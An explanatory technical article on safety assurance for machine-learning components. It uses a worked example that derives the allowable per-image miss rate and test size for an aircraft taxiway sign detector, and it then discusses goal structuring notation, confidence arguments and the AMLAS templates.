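ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 rely more on tables that show how strongly each technique is recommended at each grade. Under ISO 26262, testing each condition separately is "recommended" for the lower ASILs and "highly recommended" for ASIL D. Developers can leave out a highly recommended technique, but they have to justify the omission to the assessors. IEC 61508 also requires assessors to be more independent of the developers as the SIL rises, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organization at SIL 4.

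Most of these techniques assume that people wrote the program's logic. Processing a single image executes nearly every line of the code that runs a neural network, so testers could cover every statement with a handful of images and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognizes signs.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe SILs, ASILs and DALs as cases where engineers need a graduated treatment of confidence. In their view, the argument for a less critical item must still be logically sound, but developers can save money by providing less evidence and working to less demanding thresholds.

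### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

Nobody has shown that software developed to level A fails less than once in a billion hours, even though the tables put that grade and that failure rate in the same row. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that judging a system by its compliance with a standard has not been validated or calibrated, and can ignore factors as basic as the size of the program. If a safety case depends mainly on the development process and expert judgement, they suggest lowering the claimed SIL by at least two levels, so evidence that seems to justify SIL 3 would support SIL 1 at most.

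One reply is that rigour has a different purpose. According to Pai, aviation's guidelines aim for adequate confidence that the software implements its design correctly. Developers gain this confidence by finding and correcting errors, and a program with no errors has a failure probability of zero. On this view, careful development is evidence that a program may have no errors, but little evidence of how often a program with errors would fail. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts find it easier to believe that a simple program has no errors than that a complex one has errors but almost never fails.

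There is also some evidence that judgements based on process can be right. In the early 1990s, British regulators were deciding whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had a software-based protection system. The original requirement was a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 per demand, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The regulators reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. They accepted that the software met this figure because of its development process and an extensive analysis of the code. After the reactor was licensed, statistical tests of the software supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

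This is encouraging, but it is one system with a modest target. It does not show that the same evidence would have justified a target of 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in a billion. Bishop and colleagues also note that it was never clear how confident the regulators needed to be. The reply gives developers a good reason to work more rigorously when more is at stake, but assessors still cannot infer a failure rate from the grade.

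### Why a learned component needs both

Engineers give conventional aircraft hardware a target failure rate because its parts break at random, at a rate they can estimate from past failures. They give software only a grade, because its failures come from mistakes that developers can try to remove. A learned component does not fit this division because it runs as software, but removing every mistake is not a realistic aim.

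Pai therefore expects aviation authorities to require both a level and a target failure rate for learned components. A rate makes sense because developers already measure how often a model is wrong, and those errors can cause the whole system to fail. Testing can feasibly check the target for a minor failure, $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, nobody can test a learned component for the billion hours needed, which is also true of ordinary software.

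The grade remains useful because a measured error rate is reliable only if the work behind it was done properly. If test images leaked into the training data, the model will look better than it is. Somebody may have labelled the images wrongly, or installed a different version of the model from the one that passed the tests. A more rigorous process makes such mistakes less likely, while testing on more images will not necessarily reveal them. The component also contains ordinary code for preparing images and processing the results, which developers can check in the usual ways.

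Turning the target rate into a requirement on the model is harder. Pai finds that the available aviation guidance does not explain how to do this, which metrics to choose, or what values to accept.

### What the AI-specific documents require

The most general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety. It notes that some established safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has the same text.

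The report classifies a use of AI in two ways. The usage level depends on what the AI does. Level A covers AI inside a working safety system, level B covers AI that engineers use only during development, and level C covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly. At level D, the designers have isolated the AI so well that it cannot affect the safety function. The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to assure the AI:

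| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What engineers can rely on** | Existing safety standards | Existing standards, plus additional methods | No known methods that reduce the risk enough |
| **Usage levels A to C** | Apply the existing standards | Find an "appropriate set of requirements" | No known solution |
| **Usage level D** | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards |

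One component can belong to several classes. The C++ library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A pedestrian detector that can trigger a car's brakes is at usage level A, so its developers need the model to be in Class II.

The classification gives no failure rate or required confidence for any combination, whereas users of the older standards could look up many such thresholds. Developers choose the properties they want, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the results. They then have to show that these criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The report suggests doing this in an assurance case.

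The TS 22440 series of specifications is meant to turn this advice into requirements. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, as a project that began in February 2025. Its requirements are for use alongside existing safety standards, so the series would not replace the SIL tables. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

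For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (PAS 8800, 2024) covers data, design, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument, according to its summary. A revision may follow. A list of new work from ISO (2026) includes proposals, dated 10 February, for one part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements.

A separate project could introduce numerical limits. In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported that China would lead an international standard on AI safety in cars, with a Chinese and an American expert jointly in charge. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), the researcher Li Bo gives a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems for different driving situations. This rate is 10,000 times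 the ASIL D limit for hardware, but the comparison may be unfair because Li does not explain what counts as an incident. Li also does not say how confident a manufacturer would have to be of meeting the limit.

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published a concept paper with guidance on machine-learning applications in 2024. Pai notes that some regulatory publications propose linking a model's performance metrics to the target rates for the aircraft, while industry guidelines are still in preparation. DNV, a classification society that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, that also builds on claims and evidence.

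A US Department of Defense framework covers AI more broadly. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. It requires developers to assess the risks but lets them choose the method, and it leaves many other details open so that they can apply existing standards. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the people who have to accept the case.

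### Choosing a number

If no document supplies a required confidence, somebody on the project has to choose one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a simple form for the decision: accept a claim $c$ on the basis of evidence $e$ if

$$P(c \mid e) > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. They generally advise against putting numbers on individual pieces of evidence, and prefer grades such as "low", "medium" and "high". By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby saw more use for a number when comparing items with different risk levels, provided that reviewers have already checked the logic of the argument. The threshold then becomes a balance between the cost of more evidence and the confidence it would buy.

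Critics worry that numbers give a false sense of precision, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger supports them. Engineers had serious concerns about how the booster's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that didn't adequately account for unknowns. Words can also mislead. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" of success differently.

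A confidence percentage stated without its assumptions can be as ambiguous as "fair chance". For example, with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 and a claim of 1 in 10,000, the required confidence was 91% under one assumption about the worst case and 99.91% under another. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore record how badly the component might perform if the claim is false, and the evidence that rules out anything worse.

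## A worked example: an aircraft sign detector

For an aircraft warning system, Pai starts with a limit on how often the crew's alert may fail and derives from it, step by step, a limit on how often a neural network may be wrong about a single image. Pai believes nobody had made this connection systematically before. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had already studied the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai reuses their hazard assessment and most of their numbers, and corrects parts of their analysis.

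While the aircraft taxis, the network checks each camera image for a No Entry sign. Ordinary code then confirms the sign if enough of 12 successive results are detections. Pai treats the network and this code as one learned component. When the component confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew through the flight warning system.

The number 12 depends on how early the pilot needs the alert. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. The detector has to work from up to 85 metres away, so it has 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, before the pilot needs the alert. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* gives a minimum of 10 images per second for the camera of a similar system. At that rate, the camera takes 12 images in 1.2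 seconds.

### Why a missed sign counts as minor

A missed sign is minor because pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves and slow down near a restricted area. The alert is only extra protection in case they are distracted. The limit for a minor failure is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

An assessor could question this rating. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, examines a system that tells pilots about other aircraft nearby. It rates a total loss of that system as minor if the crew gets a warning that it is unavailable, and as major if not. A detector that misses a sign gives no warning either. But a taxiing pilot who notices the sign late can stop within 20 metres, which is impossible in flight.

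The rating also depends on having a pilot. *CoDANN II* dealt with an advisory system, but EASA (2026) has since proposed guidance for more advanced automation, including operations where the human user is not present. In those operations, a missed sign could not be rated minor on the grounds that the pilot would see it.

### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert. The flight warning system or the controller can cause it, and the controller can malfunction because the learned component's output is wrong. These parts are in series with no backup, so a failure in any one of them can make the alert malfunction. Their failure probabilities roughly add up, and the total has to stay within the limit.

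An aircraft fault tree normally contains probabilities only for random hardware failures. Pai makes an exception for the learned component, because its wrong answers also occur at some rate.

The component's limit then follows from the limit for the alert:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Malfunction of the alert | 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| The same limit over an average flight of 4 hours | 4 in 1,000 per flight |
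| The learned component's share | 4 in 10,000 per flight |
| The share for each sign, with an average of 2 signs per flight | 2 in 10,000 |

Pai states the last limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and another on its way back. The component's share is a tenth of the total, but engineers could allow it more if they allowed the other parts less.

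Pai kept these figures but corrected the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert only as a loss of the alerting system, but an alert can also be missing because the network did not recognize the sign, even when every part of the system is working. For a learned component, this second case is more worrying because a check for broken equipment would not detect it.

### From a missed sign to a missed image

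Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability $p$, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in another no more likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

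Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ images the detector misses. For example, there are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12.

If $p$ is 0.1, the sum is about 0.00005, or 1 missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit of 2 in 10,000. The sum reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of images in testing, and its true miss rate, which nobody can measure exactly, to be at most 12.4%.

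It may seem odd that such an unreliable network is good enough. The rule tolerates up to 6 misses, and 7 misses out of 12 are very unlikely if each has only a 10% chance. How unreliable the network may be depends heavily on the rule:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest per-image miss probability that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.17 |
| 6 | about 0.12 |
| 7 | about 0.08 |

Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation to choose 5 detections and a miss probability of up to 0.19. A component with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, which is twice the limit.

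Some requirements on sign detectors have no such derivation. Schumann lists a precision of at least 95% for the similar system without tying the figure to a failure rate. Precision is the proportion of reported signs that are correct. A network that reports only one sign in ten but is always correct when it does has a precision of 100%, yet it would be useless for warning the crew.

### How many images the test needs

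A network that misses 10% of the test images could still have a true miss rate above 12.4%, if the test images happened to be easy ones. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of this. For $n$ independent images drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet,

$$\Pr(|\text{true miss rate} - \text{measured miss rate}| > \varepsilon) \le \delta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the measurement that the engineers will accept, and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the probability of a larger one. Solving for the number of images gives

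$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and $\delta$ to 0.001. The result is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}392.02$$

so the test needs 26,393 images.

The choice of $\delta$ is the closest the derivation comes to setting a required confidence. Pai picks 1 in 1,000 because it is "proportional to the order of magnitude" of the safety target. This convention is sensible because a more dangerous failure then requires a more trustworthy test, but no calculation connects the two numbers. The target limits how often the alert may fail, and $\delta$ limits how often a test of this size would mislead the engineers. The value also matches the limit for the whole alert rather than the component's own, stricter limit.

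Bloomfield and colleagues' worst-case formula is stricter. If the engineers treat $\delta$ as their doubt, and assume that a component that performs worse than the test showed misses every sign, a doubt of 1 in 1,000 is five times the component's limit. A successful test would show a true miss rate of at most 0.112, or about 1 missed sign in 10,000. That allows a doubt of roughly 1 in 10,000, and the test would need about 34,600 images.

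This is only about 30% more, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Increasing the precision of the measurement takes far more images than increasing the confidence. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of images, whereas cutting $\delta$ to a tenth adds only about 8,000.

Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai suggests using a normal approximation instead, which would require about 6,800 images at a miss rate near 10% with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

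The images must also be independent, and this condition is harder to meet. Twelve images from one approach to a sign show the same sign in the same weather. If engineers used only one image per approach, they would need 26,393 approaches, or about 13,200 flights with two signs each. With that much data, they could also run the component on whole approaches and count the missed signs directly.

### If the failure were more serious

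If an assessor rated the missed sign as major instead of minor, the limit for the alert would be 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. With everything else unchanged, the component could miss only 2 signs in a million. Pai does not work this case out, but the formula still applies. For a per-image miss probability of 0.06, the first two terms are

$$792 \times 0.06^7 \times 0.94^5 + 495 \times 0.06^8 \times 0.94^4 \approx 0.0000017$$

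and the remaining terms are negligible. This is just within the limit, and the break-even point is about 0.0615.

The network only has to be about twice as good to meet a target 100 times stricter. The detector misses a sign only if the network misses it in at least 7 images, so the probability of missing a sign is roughly proportional to $p^7$, and halving $p$ divides that probability by about $2^7 = 128$.

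The number of test images needed grows faster than the improvement required of the network. Suppose engineers keep Pai's proportions, with a limit of 0.05 in testing and a measurement error of at most half the remaining gap, and also make $\delta$ 100 times smaller. They then need about 185,000 independent images, seven times as many as before. Most of the increase comes from the smaller measurement error.

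Another option is to change the design. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes a version that can brake automatically, which its designers rated one assurance level above the version that only informs the pilot. They used two different networks, built by different people in different programming languages and trained on images from separate flight simulators. A monitor compares the two answers and marks the output as invalid if they disagree about the type of sign or differ too much on its position in the image. The designers argue that each network therefore needs only the lower assurance level.

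A monitor like this can turn a silent failure into one that the crew knows about, which in the traffic example reduces the severity from major to minor. It helps less if both networks miss the same sign, because then they agree. Fog that causes one network to miss a sign could easily cause the other to miss it too.

### When the images fail together

The same problem arises between successive images. Fog that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they come from one camera moving through one scene.

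In the extreme case, all 12 images fail together, and a network that misses 10% of images causes the component to miss 10% of signs instead of 1 in 20,000. That 10% failure rate is 500 times the limit. The network still misses exactly 10% of images, so it passes the test.

A less extreme case also breaks the limit. Suppose the images fail only in pairs, so that each error lasts a fifth of a second and an approach consists of six independent pairs, each with a 10% chance of a miss. Seven missed images now require at least four missed pairs, and the component misses about 1.3 signs in 1,000, which is six times the limit.

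*CoDANN II* distinguishes two kinds of error. Sometimes a network gets one particular image wrong, and changing a single pixel might correct the error. Such errors should be close to independent. But if the network is working in conditions that are intrinsically harder, or for which it had little training data, an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely.

Studies of cars suggest that the second kind is common. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the assumption of independence unrealistic for detectors that update frequently, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. In *TRIM* (2026), a monitor used a detector's internal activity on driving data to predict when the detector would miss an object. Its predictions for 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the whole 12-image window on the taxiway, were only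 modestly worse than those for the present moment. The study covered just one detector and did not track which object was missed, so it does not prove that the same object stays undetected, but it is evidence against treating the 12 images as independent chances.

Assuming that misses are independent sometimes gives a plainly unbelievable probability of failure. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car loses track of a stopped car ahead after 9 missed detections in a row, and another 5 lead to a crash. If each miss had an independent probability of 10%, 14 in a row would happen once in 100 trillion sequences.

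An average can also hide conditions in which the detector misses a sign in every image. *Runway Sign Classifier* specifies images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, height and sideways position, which makes 1,296 combinations. If all were equally common and the detector missed every sign in one of them, the miss rate per image would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, but that combination alone would account for about 8 missed signs in 10,000, nearly four times the limit.

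Pai defends the binomial formula by saying that it only sets the requirements. Engineers must verify them by testing the component on realistic, correlated sequences, and one of the requirements is the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Pai also argues that random errors lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random errors are the minimum that the component must meet.

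The first part of this defence works, provided engineers test for missed signs on whole sequences, because correlated failures would then show up in the results. But the per-image limit becomes a design target, and meeting it is no evidence that the component meets the safety limit. The second part is weaker, because a network with a 10% miss rate can do far worse than random if its misses occur together. Pai's statement that the requirements meet the safety limit "by construction" therefore holds only if the images are independent.

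Engineers could instead build the correlation into the argument. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, bounds the rate of dangerous sequences separately for each condition, such as rain or snow, and can use a different formula for each to get from errors in single images to errors in sequences. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) reserves part of the permitted risk for situations where the robot's model cannot make safe detections, and adds a margin for correlation over time.

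The sign detector would have little risk to reserve. If its network misses 10% of images independently in ordinary conditions, those misses alone use up a quarter of the limit. At most about 1.5 approaches in 10,000 could then take place in conditions where the network misses all 12 images. If fog hid the sign on 1 approach in 1,000, the component would fail its requirement however good the network was in clear weather.

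### False alarms and other omissions

The binomial calculation covers only approaches where a No Entry sign is present. Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one, that the camera works normally, that the images reach the network uncorrupted and that the network's miss rate stays constant. Pai leaves a full validation of the method to later work.

The most important omission is false alarms. In the fault tree, the component's limit covers both missing a sign and detecting one that is not there, but Pai applies all of it to missed signs. Pai admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and proposes a multinomial model that would include both kinds of error.

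False alarms also have many more opportunities to occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images without one, and that these errors are independent. The chance of 6 or more false detections in a window of 12 images is only about 1 in 1,850. But a ten-minute taxi at 10 images per second contains 500 separate windows, so the crew would get a false alert on nearly one taxi in four. Requiring 7 detections instead of 6 would cut this to about one in 40, but it would also lower the network's allowable miss rate on images that contain a sign from 12% to about 8%.

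## Writing the required confidence into a goal structuring notation diagram

An assessor of the sign detector needs to see what supports each claim, and a goal structuring notation (GSN) diagram shows this. Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Its current rules are in version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

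### Six elements and two links

| Element | Shape | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that defines or limits the scope of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
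| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. A "SupportedBy" arrow has a solid head and leads from a goal to whatever supports it, directly or through a strategy. An "InContextOf" arrow has a hollow head and leads from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Authors may not draw loops, because a goal would then help to support itself. They put a hollow diamond under any goal they have not yet developed.

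A goal must also be worded as a single statement that can be true or false, while a solution must only name the evidence. "Image test results" is a proper solution, but "Image tests prove that the network is reliable" is not, because it states a conclusion, which belongs in a goal.

### The sign detector's claim

With Pai's numbers, and with invented limits on the light and weather, part of the sign detector's diagram could look like this:

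```
G1  The learned component fails to confirm a No Entry sign
    in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
 |
 |-- in context of --> C1  The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots,
 |                         in daylight, on dry taxiways.
 |-- in context of --> C2  Hazard assessment (missing alert: minor)
 |-- in context of --> A1  Nothing else in view looks like
 |                         a No Entry sign.
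 |
 |-- supported by [ACP1] --> S1  Argument from single images
                                 to whole signs
      |
      |-- G2  The code confirms a sign whenever the network
      |       detects it in at least 6 of 12 images.
      |         |-- supported by --> Sn1  Code test records
      |
      |-- G3  The network misses a sign in at most 12.4% of images.
                |-- supported by [ACP2] --> Sn2  Results for 26,393

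test images
```

The target failure rate goes inside G1 because it is part of what makes the claim true or false. The operating domain and the risk level are context. Context applies to everything below the goal, so G3 also covers only dry taxiways in daylight, and images from a rainy night would not support it. A justification could record that the limit in G1 comes from the fault tree.

Showing the risk level is useful because the level depends on what the detector is used for. If a manufacturer reused this argument for an autonomous aircraft, C2 would no longer apply, and a reviewer could follow its arrow back to the limit that has to change.

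The arrows through S1 represent the claim that G1 is true if G2 and G3 are true. This claim holds only if the network's misses are close to independent, and the diagram doesn't show whether they are.

### Where the confidence goes

Core GSN has no field for a confidence value. The arrow from G3 to Sn2 represents an assertion that the test results are sufficient to establish the claim, but it does not show how confident anyone is in that assertion, or needs to be.

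Writing "with 95% confidence" into G3 would turn a claim about the network into a claim about what somebody is entitled to believe. G1 would then no longer follow, because the number of signs the component misses depends on the network and not on anyone's beliefs about it.

According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), an assurance case should state how much confidence is acceptable and why, and how the confidence achieved compares with that criterion. Authors can do this in a separate argument about confidence.

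### Assurance claim points

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed marking a link in the diagram with a small black square, called an assurance claim point (ACP). The square's label refers to a separate argument for trusting that link.

In the sign detector's diagram, the argument at ACP1 has to show that G2 and G3 are enough to establish G1, so it should cover the independence of the images. The argument at ACP2 has to show that the image test is good enough evidence for G3. The author could add another square on the arrow to C2 and argue there that the hazard assessment suits this aircraft.

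A confidence argument should give a sceptical reader grounds for believing the assertion. It should also show that the author has looked for gaps in the available knowledge (Hawkins and colleagues call these assurance deficits) and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. For each gap, the author can argue that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument barely depends on the assertion.

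Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, which a fault in the word processor might have corrupted. They reply that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. Even an accurate document would no longer describe the pump if a patient had altered the device. They reply that nobody has reported such tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it and raise an alarm.

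In version 3 of the standard, a square on the element itself concerns whether the document or evidence is trustworthy, and a square on the link concerns whether it is appropriate for the claim. Mislabelled test images, for example, make the sign detector's results untrustworthy. If the images come from a flight simulator, the results may be accurate but inappropriate for a claim about real taxiways.

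The argument at ACP2 should include Pai's bound of 0.001 on the probability that the test's estimate of the miss rate is wrong by more than 0.012. That argument could begin with the goal "There is sufficient confidence that the image test establishes G3", and a context element could define "sufficient", for example as 99.9%. The diagram would then show the required confidence separately from the claim about the network.

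Hawkins and colleagues think confidence can be quantified, but that unless the evidence is purely statistical, people first have to reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from. They do not put numbers on confidence themselves but leave that to others. Calculating confidence through a whole diagram is a separate problem.

They do connect confidence to risk in another way, by saying that the effort developers spend on a gap should reflect how likely the assertion is to be false and how badly that would damage the safety argument. Developers have to choose where to spend effort because the number of confidence arguments grows quickly. In the standard's version of the insulin pump example, the top of the diagram has only one goal, one strategy and four context elements, but nine assurance claim points. For large cases, Hawkins and colleagues suggest giving priority to the assertions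 behind the most significant reductions in risk.

### Risk, confidence and conformance

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance builds on this work and recommends three connected arguments. The risk argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, such as G1, G2 and G3. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as "Trained staff labelled the test images". The conformance argument shows that the developers have followed a standard, with claims such as "The code meets the objectives for level D".

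A conformance argument may refer to the other two arguments but may not claim that the risk is low enough. This rule stops authors from presenting a development grade as if it were evidence of a failure rate.

The working group's main reason for the split is that writers of combined arguments tend to include anything that might have a bearing on safety, and reviewers then struggle to notice what is missing. Hawkins and colleagues found that separating safety from confidence made their arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, though they describe this experience as preliminary. One drawback is that someone who reads only the risk argument will see its claims but none of the doubts about them.

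*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea to systems in service by proposing "operational claim points", which connect the argument made at design time to a separate argument about operation.

### Drawing the objections

Authors can also put doubts into the diagram. Version 3 of GSN has an extension that lets them draw a challenge as a dashed arrow from an objection to the element or link in dispute. A cross marks an element or link that the objection has defeated.

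To challenge the argument for the sign detector, a reviewer could add the goal "Fog hides the sign in several images in a row" and support it with evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard cautions that it is easy to challenge the wrong thing. The image test results may be correct, so the reviewer should challenge S1, the step from single images to whole signs. The developers could try to respond with a challenge of their own, but they might do better to redraw the argument so that tests on whole approaches support G1 directly.

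The team has to decide what a cross means for the rest of the diagram. In the standard's worked example, a challenge defeats its target until somebody answers it, but a team may instead treat it as an open question. Experts also have to judge how much of the rest of the argument is affected. In the same example, a strategy fails but the experts still consider the goal above it true, which leaves that goal without support until somebody repairs the argument. The extension therefore records which objections people have raised and what happened to them, but not how much confidence remains.

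### Sideclaims in another notation

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation that shows the steps between claims in more detail. An argument node connects a claim to its subclaims, and a sideclaim gives the reason the subclaims are enough. For the sign detector, the sideclaim could be "A miss in one image does not make a miss in another more likely". It needs support like any other claim, and a reviewer who rejects it rejects the whole step. Bloomfield and Rushby's method also uses sideclaims.

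In GSN, a strategy is optional and only describes the approach. The strategy "Argument from single images to whole signs" does not mention independence. A careful author will state independence as an assumption or argue for it at ACP1, but the diagram is valid GSN without it.

CAE has an advantage here for learned components, because the weak point is often the step from test data to real use rather than the test result itself. But a sideclaim is also either true or false, so it does not record the required confidence.

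### AMLAS: templates for a learned component

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) gives a GSN template that developers can use as a starting point for a learned component's safety case. The template has six assurance claim points, which cover the model's safety requirements, its operating environment, the model itself, the development data, the test data and the verification results. At each point, developers list the properties they need and show which of their activities achieved them. For a medical scanner model, they might require complete data and show that the training set includes scans from all four types of machine that the hospitals use.

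Paterson and colleagues present a fuller method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with a GSN template, and engineers replace the placeholders with details of their own system. The example is a detector that recognizes stop signs for a self-driving car:

| Stage | Main claim | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment | Detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it |
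| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those safety requirements | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads do not have, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The developers have built the model well enough | Choose the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections |
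| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use | Add fog until the model falls below the limit |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which stores the model less precisely |

Engineers may have to go back to an earlier stage, even after deployment. When hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, the developers found hazards they had not identified during design, so they had to revisit the hazard analysis that stage 1 is based on. In one of these hazards, the tool classified the tissue correctly but marked too little of it on the map.

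### Where the risk enters

The risk enters AMLAS at stage 1 as safety requirements on the component. Engineers derive these requirements beforehand by analysing the hazards of the whole vehicle, and the template includes an explicit assumption that this analysis has identified the right ones.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest first deciding how many signs the car can be allowed to miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. The engineers then consider how many stop signs the car will meet, how many images it will take of each, and how far away it has to start braking. The resulting requirements are to detect the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Unlike Pai, they do not show how these numbers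 are calculated from the risk.

At stage 2, engineers restate the safety requirements in terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with a limit on mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how accurately it locates the signs.

After this translation, a model can meet the limit and still fail the safety requirement. Suppose that a model detects the stop sign in 90% of the images, locates it well and never reports a sign that is not there. By the usual definition, its average precision is 0.90, so it meets the limit. But it misses the sign in 10% of the images, and the safety requirement allows only 5%.

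Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is rarely enough to define safe performance, and that engineers must show that their chosen limit satisfies all three requirements. The template includes a goal where engineers must argue this, but using the template cannot establish that their argument is correct.

### Where AMLAS leaves the confidence to judgement

The templates often use the word "sufficient", for example in the claims that the data are sufficient and that the test data are sufficient to verify each requirement. Several of these claims have a justification element next to them, where engineers explain their reasoning. AMLAS has no table showing how many test images a given risk level requires or how much doubt it permits.

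The diagrams also leave out some confidence arguments. Paterson and colleagues say engineers may need one for each piece of context at stage 1, such as the description of the operating environment, but they omit these from the template for clarity. They also list unsolved problems, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of the data on safety grounds.

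A general method can reasonably leave the threshold open, because a missed stop sign and a missed tumour have different consequences. But two teams could fill in the same template with very different amounts of evidence and both call it sufficient. A project that uses AMLAS should therefore get its required confidence from an industry standard or from whoever will approve the system, and write it into the confidence arguments before seeing the test results.

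### A version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system generates much of its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. The adapted version keeps the six stages, but stage 3 produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. Engineers must also argue that the simulator behaves like the real world and covers enough of the situations the system will meet.

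The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Because the learned controller drives the whole vehicle, the engineers use the vehicle's safety requirements directly and avoid the translation that caused trouble for the stop-sign detector.

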